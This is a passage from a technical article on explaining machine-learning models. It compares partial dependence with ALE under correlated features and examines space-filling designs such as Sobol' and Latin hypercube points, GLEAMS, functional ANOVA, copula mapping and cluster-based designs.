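$$f(x) = x_1+\tfrac12x_2^2+x_1x_2$$

All the features were standard normal, $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, and two other features had no effect. The second function had seven independent features. The third, a formula for wave interference, also had independent features. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation one fifth that of the outcome.

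On datasets of 1,250 and 10,000 observations, they trained XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs. They trained a carefully tuned version of each and a version designed to overfit. They repeated every setting 30 times, centred the curves and averaged the errors over a grid of quantiles.

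In the correlated setting, PD and ALE have different true curves for $x_1$. The centred PD curve is the straight line $x_1$, because $x_2$ averages zero. ALE uses the local slope, $1+x_2$, which averages $1+0.9x_1$ among observations with a given $x_1$, so its centred curve is $x_1+0.45(x_1^2-1)$. Each method's error below is measured against its own true curve, using tuned XGBoost models and curves computed on held-out data.

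| | PD, 1,250 observations | PD, 10,000 observations | ALE, 1,250 observations | ALE, 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.3008 | 0.1802 | 0.0471 | 0.0054 |
| Squared bias | 0.2889 | 0.1761 | 0.0216 | 0.0030 |
| Variance | 0.0123 | 0.0042 | 0.0263 | 0.0025 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding and the way the researchers estimated the variance.)

With 10,000 observations, the PD error was 33 times the ALE error, and about 98% of the PD error was squared bias. The true PD curve has a variance of about 1, so an error of 0.18 is large enough to distort its shape. Using eight times as much data reduced the ALE error to about a ninth of its previous value, but the PD error only to 60%.

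The tuned GAM had a PD error of only 0.0020 for the same feature with 10,000 observations. The true value is −4 at $x_1=-2$ and $x_2=2$, but never falls below about −0.2 along the centre of the data band. Boosted trees have no observations near that corner to learn from, but the GAM can extend the interaction it fitted inside the band, and the true function happens to have the form that a GAM assumes.

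Overfitting had no consistent effect on the PD error. With 10,000 observations, the overfitted XGBoost models had a lower PD error than the tuned ones for $x_1$ (0.10 against 0.18) but a higher one for $x_2$ (0.27 against 0.12). Tuning improves predictions for data like the training data, but the $x_1$ result shows that it can make a PD curve less accurate.

ALE lost its advantage when the features were independent, in which case PD and ALE have the same true curve. For a feature with an interaction in the seven-feature setting, tuned XGBoost models had a PD error of 0.0078 and an ALE error of 0.0166 with 10,000 observations. With 1,250 observations, the errors were 0.0416 and 0.1411. ALE's smaller samples within bins are therefore a drawback, worth accepting only if dependence would otherwise cause extrapolation.

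### Training data or held-out data

Analysts disagree about which rows to use for an effect curve. Training data are usually more plentiful, but a model may have overfitted to them. Heiß and colleagues compared three approaches, each starting from the same number of observations:

- train on all the observations and compute the curve on the same ones;
- train on 80% and compute the curve on the remaining 20%;
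- use five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, each on four fifths of the data, computes each model's curve on the fifth it has not seen, and averages the five curves.

In the experiments, using training data did not systematically increase the bias of partial dependence estimates, even for overfitted models. For tuned XGBoost models in the correlated setting with 10,000 observations, the bias for $x_1$ was 0.414 on training data, 0.420 on held-out data and 0.422 with cross-validation.

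The number of rows mattered more, particularly for ALE. With 1,250 observations, the tuned XGBoost models had an ALE error of 0.016 on training data, 0.032 with cross-validation and 0.047 on held-out data. The corresponding PD errors were 0.28, 0.30 and 0.30.

Cross-validation helped most with overfitted models, because averaging five curves cancels some of the variation between models. In the seven-feature setting, it reduced the variance of one PD curve from 0.086 on training data to 0.046. However, the result describes the average of five models, so an analyst explaining one particular model needs that model's own curve.

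Heiß and colleagues conclude that training data are safe for effect curves and often preferable. This advice doesn't apply to permutation importance. PD and ALE don't use outcomes once the model is trained, but permutation importance compares predictions with outcomes, so on training data it can give high scores to features that the model used to memorise those data. The simulations also had few features and only two types of model, and just one setting had correlated features.

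### More points leave the extrapolation error unchanged

In the correlated setting with 1,250 observations, the held-out background sample had 250 rows. The tuned XGBoost models' PD curve for $x_1$ had a total error of 0.3008, of which 0.0004 was estimation variance. An unlimited number of rows from the same distribution would therefore have reduced the error only to about 0.3004. The grid points were quantiles of $x_1$, so no value was unusual on its own, and the error came from their combinations with $x_2$.

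Common ways of showing uncertainty would not have revealed this. Molnar and colleagues advise analysts to recompute a PD curve with different samples, and also to retrain the model if they want to learn about the data instead of one particular model. Their example uses random forests trained on 100 observations, in which one feature had no effect. Ten curves from one forest varied with the background sample, and ten newly trained forests added the variation between models, but a single curve would have shown neither kind of variation.

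Repetition measures the two variances but not the bias. With 10,000 observations, the PD curves from repeatedly trained XGBoost models had a typical standard deviation of about 0.065, while their typical bias was 0.42. Plotted together, the curves would lie close to each other but far from the true one. A finer grid or a more evenly spread background sample would not fix this, even if the sample came from a space-filling design that covers all features at once. Reducing the bias requires a model that predicts better in the corners, or a target distribution that gives those corners less weight.

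## Covering the whole input space: space-filling and low-discrepancy designs

The grids described so far supply values for one or two features and leave the others at their observed values. A space-filling design supplies values for every feature, so all its points are artificial. It spreads these points evenly over a region of input space, usually a box that spans each feature's lowest to highest value. Rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 turns the box into a unit cube with one dimension per feature.

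An even grid over the whole input space quickly becomes too large to use, since ten values for each of six features make a million combinations. A small grid has too few values per feature. *Quasi-Monte Carlo Methods* (Hickernell, Kirk and Sorokin, 2025) gives an example with 64 grid points in six dimensions, where each feature has only two values and a plot of any two features shows just four distinct points. Random points don't overlap in such plots, but they leave clusters and gaps. Latin hypercube samples and Sobol' sequences give every feature many values and spread them more evenly than random sampling does.

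### Latin hypercube samples

A Latin hypercube sample of $n$ points divides each feature's range into $n$ equal intervals and puts exactly one point in each interval. *A Methodology for Effective Surrogate Learning in Complex Optimization* (2026) gives the formula for features that run from $a$ to $b$:

$$x_{ij} = a + (b-a)\,\frac{\pi_j(i)-u_{ij}}{n}$$

Here $\pi_j$ is a random ordering of the numbers 1 to $n$, drawn separately for each feature $j$. It determines which interval contains point $i$. The random number $u_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, determines where in that interval the point lies.

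Suppose the orderings for a sample of four points with two features are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, 1, 4, 2. For simplicity, let every $u_{ij}$ be 0.5, which puts each point in the middle of its intervals.

| Point | Interval of $x_1$ | $x_1$ | Interval of $x_2$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.625 | 4 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.875 | 2 | 0.375 |

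Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, describe Latin hypercube sampling as extending the Latin square to any number of dimensions. In a four-by-four Latin square, every row and every column contains one point.

The method guarantees an even sample for each feature separately but not for combinations of features. If both orderings happened to be 1, 2, 3, 4, all the points would lie on the diagonal. The method also ignores any dependence between features. It in effect makes an even grid for each feature and then shuffles every column, whereas permutation importance shuffles only one.

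### Sobol' sequences

A Sobol' sequence also balances combinations of features. Ilya Sobol' published the construction in 1967. It produces every point from a short list of starting points, using a rule on binary digits. In two dimensions, the first three starting points are (0.5, 0.5) for the digit worth 1, (0.25, 0.75) for the digit worth 2 and (0.125, 0.625) for the digit worth 4. Point number 6 then takes three steps:

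1. Write the number in binary. Six is 110, or 4 + 2.
2. Take the starting points for the digits that are 1, here (0.125, 0.625) and (0.25, 0.75).
3. Write their coordinates in binary and compare them digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they agree.

The digits after a binary point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. The first coordinates are 0.001 and 0.010, which combine to 0.011, or 0.375. The second coordinates are 0.101 and 0.110, which also combine to 0.011, so point 6 is (0.375, 0.375). The same rule gives each of the first eight points.

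| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

Repeated halving can cut the square into eight equal rectangles in four ways: eight columns, eight rows, two columns by four rows, or four columns by two rows. Each of the 32 rectangles contains exactly one point. A Latin hypercube sample of eight points guarantees this only for the 16 full rows and columns. *On dropping the first Sobol' point* (Owen, 2020) counts 80 balanced rectangles for the first 16 Sobol' points.

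The balance is harder to keep in higher dimensions. When Hickernell and colleagues add a third coordinate to the same eight points, one box with an eighth of the cube's volume contains two points and the box next to it contains none.

Analysts often scramble the sequence by changing its digits at random in a way that preserves the balance. Scrambling moves the first point away from the corner at zero, and repeating it with new random digits gives an estimate of the error.

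### Discrepancy and the error of an average

Discrepancy measures how unevenly a set of points covers the cube. For any box with one corner at the origin, compare the share of the points inside it with its volume. The star discrepancy is the largest difference over all such boxes $B$, which *The Cuba Library*, a paper on integration software, writes as

$$D^* = \sup_B\left|\frac{\text{number of points in } B}{n} - \mathrm{vol}(B)\right|$$

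For the eight Sobol' points above, the worst box runs from 0 to just beyond 0.75 along both axes. It contains seven of the eight points but covers only 56% of the area, so the discrepancy is 0.875 − 0.5625 = 0.31.

Discrepancy matters because it limits the error when an analyst averages a function over the points to estimate its average over the cube. The Koksma-Hlawka inequality gives the limit:

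$$\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)-\int_{[0,1]^d} f(x)\,dx\right| \le V(f)\,D^*$$

The variation $V(f)$ measures how much the function rises and falls, including through interactions between features. It does not depend on the points, which alone determine $D^*$.

With $n$ independent random points, the typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the function over the cube. For low-discrepancy points and a function of finite variation, *Combining Normalizing Flows and Quasi-Monte Carlo* (2024) gives an error of order $(\log n)^d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features. Owen gives an exponent of $d-1$, which applies at favourable sample sizes such as powers of 2. Without the logarithm, 100 times as many points would cut the error to a hundredth, compared with a tenth for random points.

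Hickernell and colleagues compared three kinds of points on a six-dimensional integral from physics. The error fell roughly as $n^{-1/5}$ for a grid, $n^{-1/2}$ for random points and nearly $n^{-1}$ for scrambled Sobol' points. In large samples, the error for Sobol' points was several orders of magnitude smaller than the error for random points. Owen shows that scrambled Sobol' points can achieve an error close to $n^{-3/2}$ for very smooth functions.

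### When the gain disappears

With many features, the logarithm can cancel the advantage over random points. With 32,768 points, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.0055. For two features, $(\log n)^2/n$ is 0.0033, but for ten, $(\log n)^{10}/n$ is about 450,000, which is too large to be a useful bound. Owen considers such bounds misleadingly pessimistic because they describe the worst possible function. Scrambling also guarantees, for any function of finite variance, that the typical error is at most a fixed multiple of the error from random points, with no logarithmic factor.

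High dimension is still a practical problem. *Computational Investigation of Low-Discrepancy Sequences in Simulation Algorithms for Bayesian Networks* (2013) warns that high-dimensional problems need much larger samples before low-discrepancy points beat random ones. Hickernell and colleagues computed a related discrepancy for Sobol' points in up to 64 dimensions. In the higher dimensions, it fell no faster than the $n^{-1/2}$ rate of random points over the sample sizes they tried, up to roughly 10,000. The faster rate largely returned when they gave each successive feature less weight. A model with 64 features can therefore still benefit from low-discrepancy points if only a few features strongly affect its predictions.

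The form of the function matters too. One of Owen's test functions multiplies one term per feature, which produces spikes of opposite sign at the corners of the cube. The function is purely an interaction among all the features, and he calls it surprisingly hard for Sobol' points even in modest dimensions. A classifier whose output jumps from 0 to 1 across a slanted boundary has infinite variation, so the Koksma-Hlawka inequality gives no bound on the error. A decision tree's jumps run parallel to the axes, so its variation is finite but can still be large.

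Low-discrepancy points can also lose their advantage when used carelessly. Sobol' points are balanced at powers of 2, so Owen warns that 1,000 of them may give a less accurate average than 512. Some analysts skip the first point because it lies at the origin. For the smooth functions Owen tested, skipping it slowed the fall in error from about $n^{-3/2}$ to $n^{-1}$.

In Heiß and colleagues' simulation with correlated features, sampling noise was a tiny part of the partial-dependence error, so even a perfectly computed average would improve many explanations very little.

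### Designs from computer experiments

Space-filling designs became popular in computer experiments, in which engineers study a simulator by choosing its inputs. Owen gives the example of a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. Its ten inputs include a wing area between 150 and 200 square feet and a paint weight between 0.025 and 0.08 pounds per square foot. Any wing area can go with any paint weight, and the formula applies to a large wing with heavy paint just as it does to an average one.

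When each simulator run takes hours, engineers often train a faster model, called a surrogate, on a limited number of runs. *SMRS* (2025), a proposal for reporting standards, lists Latin hypercube, Sobol' and similar designs as common choices for these runs. Qian and Mahdi explain that if the runs cluster in one region, the surrogate becomes less reliable elsewhere. An even design prevents this by spreading the training data throughout the cube. Explaining the surrogate over the same cube then requires little extrapolation, as long as there are few enough inputs for the runs to be reasonably dense.

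Qian and Mahdi note that changing several inputs at once makes a simulator more likely to become unstable. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* assumes that the analyst controls the design, which it calls typical of simulation work, but also lists highly correlated inputs among the difficulties explanation methods face in engineering.

When a model is trained on recorded observations, however, nobody has chosen its training inputs to fill a cube. The model returns a prediction for a mild day with eight running hours even though its training data contain no such day. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) averages over the observed distribution, arguing that the model has never been exposed to any other. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) treats the distribution as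 one of two choices that essentially determine an explanation, so deciding to average evenly over a cube can change the explanation.

### What an even design offers

An even design is most useful on a trained model for examining inputs that are rare in the data. Suppose temperatures above 36 degrees occupy a tenth of the recorded range but occur on only one day in 1,000. A random sample of 1,024 recorded days would contain about one such day, whereas 1,024 Sobol' points would include 102 or 103 temperatures above 36 degrees. An analyst looking for absurd predictions before deployment would learn much more from the Sobol' points.

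A second advantage is lower integration error, but this helps only if the analyst wants an average over the cube, since the estimate converges to that average and not to the average over the data.

Fixed points also make explanations repeatable. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the predictions at randomly drawn artificial points, with more weight on those near the observation. Stanzione's master's thesis, *Developing a New Approach for Machine Learning Explainability*, points out that LIME draws new points each time, so two explanations of the same prediction can differ. Unscrambled Sobol' points are always the same, and an analyst can add more without discarding the earlier ones. A random sample with a saved seed would be just as repeatable, though, and repeatability doesn't make a calculation more accurate.

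*Green LIME* (2025) chooses LIME's artificial points to determine the linear model's coefficients as well as possible, rather than to cover the input space evenly. It uses optimal experimental design, which gives only a few distinct points, so it adds small random shifts to create as many as the analyst needs.

A space-filling design requires only the model and a range for each feature, so an analyst can use one without the training data, which helps if the data are confidential. But the ranges don't show which combinations of values occur, so an analyst without the data can't tell which predictions have any training data to support them.

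### How much of the cube contains data

Suppose two features each run from 0 to 1 and never differ by more than 0.2. The data then lie in a band along the diagonal of the unit square. The two empty corners are right triangles with legs of 0.8 and a combined area of $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The band therefore covers 36% of the square, and 64% of an evenly spread sample falls outside it.

With several such pairs, a point lies within the data support only if it is inside the band for every pair. If the pairs are independent, the share of points that meet this condition is the product of the shares for each pair. The next table applies this to a design of 32,768 ($2^{15}$) points.

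| Dependent pairs | Features | Share of the cube with data | Points in the data support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 36% | 11,796 |
| 2 | 4 | 13% | 4,247 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.7% | 1,529 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.7% | 550 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.6% | 198 |

With five pairs, about 200 of the 32,768 predictions are for combinations that could occur in the data. An analyst could get as many supported predictions by running the model on 200 real observations. If the features in each pair never differed by more than 0.1, only about eight predictions would be supported.

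Shuffling a single feature causes much less extrapolation than an even design, which breaks all five pairs at once. The shuffle breaks only one pair, so about 36% of the artificial points stay within the support if each feature is spread evenly over its range.

Discarding the unsupported points would leave an average over the band but would also weaken the case for using Sobol' points. Because the band's edges are slanted, restricting a function to the band generally gives it infinite variation, so the Koksma-Hlawka inequality no longer bounds the error.

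*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) analyses a dataset called Entacmaea, which has 13 yes-or-no features and 8,192 rows, one for each possible combination. When an experimenter has tested every combination once, as here, the uniform distribution and the data distribution are identical, so the disagreements between the targets disappear. On 12 randomly chosen observations, the paper's method, which takes dependence into account, gave nearly the same feature importances as SHAP.

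### Volume, frequency and categories

An even design can also give a misleading summary when the features are independent, because it weights predictions by volume instead of frequency. The earlier feature has 99 values between 0 and 10 and one at 100. If the model's prediction rises by 2 for each unit up to 10 and is flat afterwards, the average slope is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 when weighted evenly over the range, but 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 over the observations. The single outlier makes the feature look about a tenth as influential as it is for the recorded cases.

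An analyst can reduce this problem by treating each coordinate of the design as a percentile and looking up the corresponding value of the feature. A coordinate of 0.5 then becomes the median, and common values appear more often than rare ones. But the features are still sampled independently, so the design still places points in the empty corners.

Categories fit badly into a cube because they have no natural order or spacing. An analyst can assign each category an equal part of the interval from 0 to 1, but then a category with three observations gets as much weight as one with 3,000. The analyst can instead give each category its own yes-or-no column. Stanzione's credit data have 11 categories of employment status, so the 11 columns would have 2,048 combinations of yes and no, but only the 11 with a single yes describe a real applicant. If the analyst rounded an even design's coordinates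 to 0 or 1, about 0.5% of the points would have one of these 11 combinations.

Stanzione instead replaces each category with the average outcome of the observations in it. This keeps the variable in one column and gives the categories a meaningful order. But most points in an even design then fall between the categories' averages and correspond to no category.

### GLEAMS, an explanation built on Sobol' points

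GLEAMS applies a space-filling design to ordinary trained models. Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, wanted one set of model runs to provide both explanations of single predictions and an overall ranking of features. LIME needs new runs for every prediction, 5,000 of them by their account. GLEAMS instead builds a simple copy of the model once, as follows:

1. Set a range for each feature, either from the training data or from the user's knowledge.
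2. Spread Sobol' points over the resulting box and run the model on them.
3. Fit a linear model to the predictions.
4. If the fit is poor, split the box in two along one feature, at the point where the linear model's errors point to the strongest change in behaviour.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 in each part until the linear model explains 95% of the variance there or too few points remain.

The result is a piecewise-linear surrogate, which has a different linear model in each rectangular cell. To explain a prediction, GLEAMS finds the observation's cell and reports the coefficients of its linear model. It can also trace how the surrogate's prediction would change if one feature took other values. The overall importance of feature $j$ is the average size of its coefficient, weighted by volume:

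$$I_j = \frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal X)}\sum_{R}\mathrm{vol}(R)\,\big|\hat\beta_j^R\big|$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the whole box, $R$ is a cell and $\hat\beta_j^R$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ in that cell. Visani and colleagues chose these weights so that a feature with a strong effect in only a tiny region would not seem important overall. But if most observations lie in that tiny region, the feature is important for most real predictions. With the outlier feature above, the formula gives 0.2. The coefficients also depend on units, so switching a floor area from square feet to square metres would multiply its importance by about 11 unless the analyst first rescaled the features.

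The paper tested GLEAMS on data about wine, house sales and patients with Parkinson's disease, using boosted trees and a neural network for each dataset. It scored the explanations on monotonicity and recall, and higher scores are better. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the size of each feature's attribution and the average change in the prediction when that feature varies. The feature varies over its whole range in the global version and within the observation's GLEAMS cell in the local version. For models that use only some of the features, recall is the share of those features that the explanation ranks at the top. In each table cell below, the first number is for the trees and the second is for the network.

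| Data and score | GLEAMS | PD | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, local monotonicity | 0.51, 0.77 | 0.56, 0.84 | 0.40, 0.53 | 0.38, 0.51 |
| Wine, global monotonicity | 0.36, 0.85 | 0.70, 0.89 | 0.27, 0.78 | 0.24, 0.74 |
| Wine, recall | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.87 | 0.89, 0.80 |
| Houses, local monotonicity | 0.37, −0.19 | 0.51, 0.83 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.05, 0.63 |
| Houses, global monotonicity | 0.47, 0.24 | 0.38, 0.82 | 0.37, 0.81 | 0.23, 0.63 |
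| Houses, recall | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.99, 0.69 | 0.85, 0.74 |
| Parkinson's, local monotonicity | 0.50, 0.01 | 0.28, 0.49 | 0.47, 0.55 | 0.10, 0.26 |
| Parkinson's, global monotonicity | 0.30, 0.36 | 0.52, 0.66 | 0.41, 0.71 | 0.31, 0.46 |
| Parkinson's, recall | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.97, 0.80 | 0.86, 0.77 |

On the wine data, GLEAMS had better monotonicity than LIME and SHAP but worse than PD. Its recall was lower than LIME's and SHAP's on every dataset and higher than PD's. Visani and colleagues describe GLEAMS as on a par with established methods, which is generous for neural networks on the other two datasets, where its local monotonicity was −0.19 and 0.01 and its ranking of the features was therefore no better than chance.

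Visani and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger number of features in those two datasets, which makes the models' behaviour more complex. PD and SHAP scores did not drop sharply on the same networks, so the likely cause is an overly crude piecewise-linear copy. The scores for the trees did not decline steadily.

The monotonicity scores also favour an even design, because they vary each feature uniformly over a range. They can't show whether the explanations describe the model's behaviour at realistic inputs.

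The paper gives the number of Sobol' points as "N=15", which almost certainly means $2^{15}$, or 32,768. With ten features, GLEAMS needs at least 22 points to make one split, so 15 points could not have produced a partition. Stanzione's thesis, which describes an earlier version of the method, lists the number of Sobol' points as an exponent of 2 in its tables of results, and the corresponding software parameter is 11 for the Boston Housing data and 12 for the credit data.

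Even 32,768 points are sparse in 15 dimensions. Splitting each feature's range in half produces 32,768 boxes, so the design averages one point per box. In the example with five dependent pairs, the 200 or so supported points could fill at most 18 cells of the minimum size. Most of the surrogate's cells, and nearly all the weight in its importance scores, would describe the model where there are no data.

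The test of fit is also weak in small cells. With up to 19 features, the minimum number of points in a cell equals the number of coefficients in its linear model. A linear model fitted to that few points can normally pass through all of them exactly, even if the original model is far from linear there. On the Boston data, Stanzione reports that the surrogate explained 90% of the variance with 2,048 points and 99 cells. Each cell therefore had an average of about 21 points for estimating 14 coefficients, and the same points were used to measure the fit.

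Visani and colleagues expect more points to improve the results but did not have time to test this. Stanzione's tests on known functions suggest that results can improve slowly as points are added. For a sum of waves, $\sum_i x_i\sin x_i$, the surrogate explained 98% of the variance with one feature and 512 points, 93% with two features and 4,096 points, and 85% with five features and 16,384 points. For a more irregular function of five features, $\cos\big(\sum_i x_i^2\big)$, doubling the number of points from 16,384 to 32,768 raised the share only from 64.3% to 64.7%.

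## Designs that follow the dependence in the data

When features depend on one another, a design that spreads points evenly over a cube puts most of them where there is no data. A random sample of real observations avoids those regions but leaves clusters and gaps. Statisticians have proposed several ways to cover the range of realistic inputs evenly.

### Weighting points by the density of the data

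The simplest repair keeps the even design and gives less weight to points where data are scarce. Giles Hooker used such weights in his generalised functional ANOVA in 2007. He objected that common diagnostics can overemphasise a function's behaviour in regions of very low probability.

A functional ANOVA writes a model as a constant plus a curve for each feature, a surface for each pair of features, and further terms for larger groups:

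$$f(x)=\sum_{S} f_S(x_S)$$

where $S$ runs over every set of features, including the empty one. The sum alone does not settle the terms, because an analyst could move any part of a feature's curve into a surface that includes the feature. Hooker settled them with a minimisation problem. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, state it as

$$\{f_S\}=\arg\min_{\{g_S\}}\int\Big(\sum_S g_S(x_S)-f(x)\Big)^2 p(x)\,dx$$

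subject to

$$\int f_S(x_S)\,g_T(x_T)\,p(x)\,dx=0 \quad\text{for every } T\subsetneq S \text{ and every function } g_T$$

Weighting by the data density, $p(x)$, makes a mismatch count heavily where observations are common and hardly at all where there are almost none. The constraint prevents each surface from including anything that a single feature's curve or the constant could express.

For an additive model, the solution gives each feature its own term, as ALE does. Interactions are harder to divide between features. If $f=x_1x_2$ and both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the solution's curve for $x_1$ is $\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}(x_1^2-1)$. At $\rho=0.9$, this is about $0.50(x_1^2-1)$, while the ALE curve is $0.45(x_1^2-1)$, the centred M plot is $0.9(x_1^2-1)$ and PD is zero.

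To estimate the terms, an analyst spreads points over the box, runs the model on them, estimates the density of the data at each point and solves a weighted least-squares problem. The function *functionalANOVA* (2019) in the R package fanova weights the points of a grid in this way, and Sobol' points could replace the grid. Dependence means the calculation requires more computation, because the analyst has to solve for all the terms together. Hooker and Mentch also note that the decomposition does not readily lead to an importance score based on permutation.

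Weighting reduces the influence of unsupported points, but the model still has to be run on them. A weighted sample is equivalent to roughly $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$ equally weighted random points. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9 and points spread evenly from −3 to 3, that is 15% of the sample size. With five such pairs, a design of 32,768 points would be equivalent to about three equally weighted points, compared with about 170 if the features were uncorrelated.

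This calculation assumes that the analyst knows the density. With ten features and ten intervals per feature, a histogram has 10 billion cells, so 10,000 observations can occupy at most one cell in a million. Density estimators therefore smooth, spreading each observation's weight over its surroundings. Too little smoothing leaves all the weight on a handful of design points, while too much gives weight to the empty corners, where even a small weight matters if the model predicts a house value of minus one million dollars.

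With many features, a density estimate improves very slowly as data are added. The mean squared error of a kernel density estimate, the usual kind, falls roughly as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$ for $n$ observations and $d$ features. At that rate, ten features need about 400,000 observations to match the accuracy that 100 observations give with one feature.

Ferrere and colleagues build each term from polynomials divided by the density of the features in that term, then fit the coefficients to the model's predictions for observed data. This avoids artificial points and requires only the density of one feature for a curve or the joint density of two for a surface, rather than the full density. On their datasets, curves and pairwise surfaces often captured most of the variance in the predictions.

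Their theory, however, requires the density to stay above a positive constant throughout a box, which excludes data with empty corners. Some condition against extreme dependence is unavoidable, because if $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the data cannot determine how much of a joint effect belongs in each curve.

### Mapping a cube through a copula

Instead of weighting the points of a cube, an analyst can move them to where the data are. This requires a copula, which describes how features depend on one another once each is on a percentile scale. The analyst also needs each feature's quantile function, which turns percentiles back into values. The mapping takes four steps:

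1. Generate Latin hypercube or Sobol' points $(Z_1,\dots,Z_d)$ in the unit cube.
2. Use the first coordinate as the percentile $U_1$ of the first feature.
3. For each later feature, find the value at percentile $Z_j$ of its conditional distribution given the percentiles already set: $U_j=C_j^{-1}(Z_j\mid U_1,\dots,U_{j-1})$.
4. Convert each percentile $U_j$ into a value of the feature.

A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.9 moves the Sobol' point (0.75, 0.25), which is well outside the band of data, to (0.75, 0.62). The first feature stays at its 75th percentile, a normal score of 0.67. Given that score, the second feature's score has a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The 25th percentile of this conditional distribution is a score of 0.31, which is the 62nd percentile of the second feature overall.

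Mondal and Mandal (2019), in *Stratified Random Sampling for Dependent Inputs*, applied the mapping to Latin hypercube samples. The design keeps the exact joint distribution, and they proved that in large samples its averages vary less than averages over random points. Earlier methods that rearranged the ranks of a Latin hypercube sample gave biased averages. Cambou, Hofert and Lemieux (2015), in *Quasi-random numbers for copula models*, adapted copula sampling to low-discrepancy points.

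The third step is practical for only a few copulas, including the normal, t and Clayton families. For most others, according to *Quasi-random sampling for multivariate distributions via generative neural networks* (2018), nobody knew how to generate low-discrepancy samples. The paper uses a neural network to learn the mapping.

A tractable copula may still fit the data poorly. A Gaussian copula would not capture the U-shaped relation in the office data, so the mapped design would include mild days with long running hours.

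Even when the mapping is correct, it turns equal volumes of the cube into regions that contain equal shares of the data, so rare inputs stay rare. An analyst looking for absurd predictions at unusual temperatures would therefore lose the main benefit of spacing points evenly over the recorded range.

### Building the design from clusters

Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2024), in *Quantization-based LHS for dependent inputs*, avoid the copula altogether. Their method needs a large sample of the dependent features, or a program that can simulate them. To produce a design of $N$ points, an analyst proceeds as follows:

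1. Run k-means clustering on the dependent features to find $N$ centres. Each centre has a cell, made up of all the points closer to it than to any other centre.
2. Draw one point at random from the data in each cell.
3. Generate a Latin hypercube sample of $N$ points for the features that are independent of the group and of one another.
4. Pair the two sets of points at random.

Cells are small where data are dense and large where data are sparse, so they hold different shares of the data. The estimate of an average prediction therefore weights each point by the probability $p_i$ of its cell:

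$$\hat\mu=\sum_{i=1}^N p_i\,f\big(U_i,V_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

where $U_i$ is the point from cell $i$ and $V_{\pi(i)}$ is the Latin hypercube point paired with it.

The random draw matters because a centre can be an impossible input. If an analyst scales the two office features to the same spread and asks for two cells, k-means puts days A and E together. Their centre is a day at 20 degrees with eight running hours. A random draw returns one of the two real days instead.

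It also makes the estimate unbiased, because the overall average is the sum of the cell averages weighted by $p_i$. When all the features belong to one dependent group, the variance is $\sum_i p_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f(U_i))$. This includes only variation within cells, so the estimate is precise when the predictions within each cell are similar. A variant for two dependent groups clusters each group separately and is unbiased only in large samples.

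Lambert and colleagues compared their designs with random sampling and with the copula mapping, using 10 to 100 points. On a flood-risk formula with three pairs of correlated inputs and an exactly known copula, both their designs and the copula design beat random sampling, and the copula design had the lower variance. Their own designs had the lower variance on five soil properties from a vineyard catchment in Beaujolais, where the form of the dependence was unknown and they had to fit a Gaussian copula. An ordinary Latin hypercube sample of the same properties produced curves of soil water content that contradicted observed physical behaviour.

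They then tested which of 12 inputs affected the output of a pesticide-runoff model, treating the soil properties as one input. A reference test on 10,000 random points found that the soil properties mattered. With 400 points, the p-value was 0.031 for the cluster design, 0.096 for the copula design and 0.18 for random sampling, so only the cluster design detected the effect at the 5% level. The paper gives a single p-value for each method, and another draw could easily have put the cluster design above the threshold or the copula design below it.

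The method works less well when there are many dependent features and few points, because the cells grow large and a single draw then represents very different observations. Random pairing also recreates impossible combinations if an analyst wrongly treats two groups as independent. Putting every feature in one group avoids these combinations and turns the design into a stratified sample of real observations.

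### Selecting a small set of real observations

Distribution compression selects real observations directly. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) use it in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* to replace the random background sample used to compute Shapley values, importance scores and effect curves. They call this "compress then explain".

The subset should resemble the full dataset as closely as possible. The researchers measure the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a kernel $k(x,x')$, a measure of similarity between two observations:

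$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k}_{\text{full, full}}+\overline{k}_{\text{subset, subset}}-2\,\overline{k}_{\text{full, subset}}$$

Each term is the average similarity over all pairs of observations from the two sets named. Baniecki and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma=\sqrt{2d}$, so similarity falls as the distance across all features together grows.

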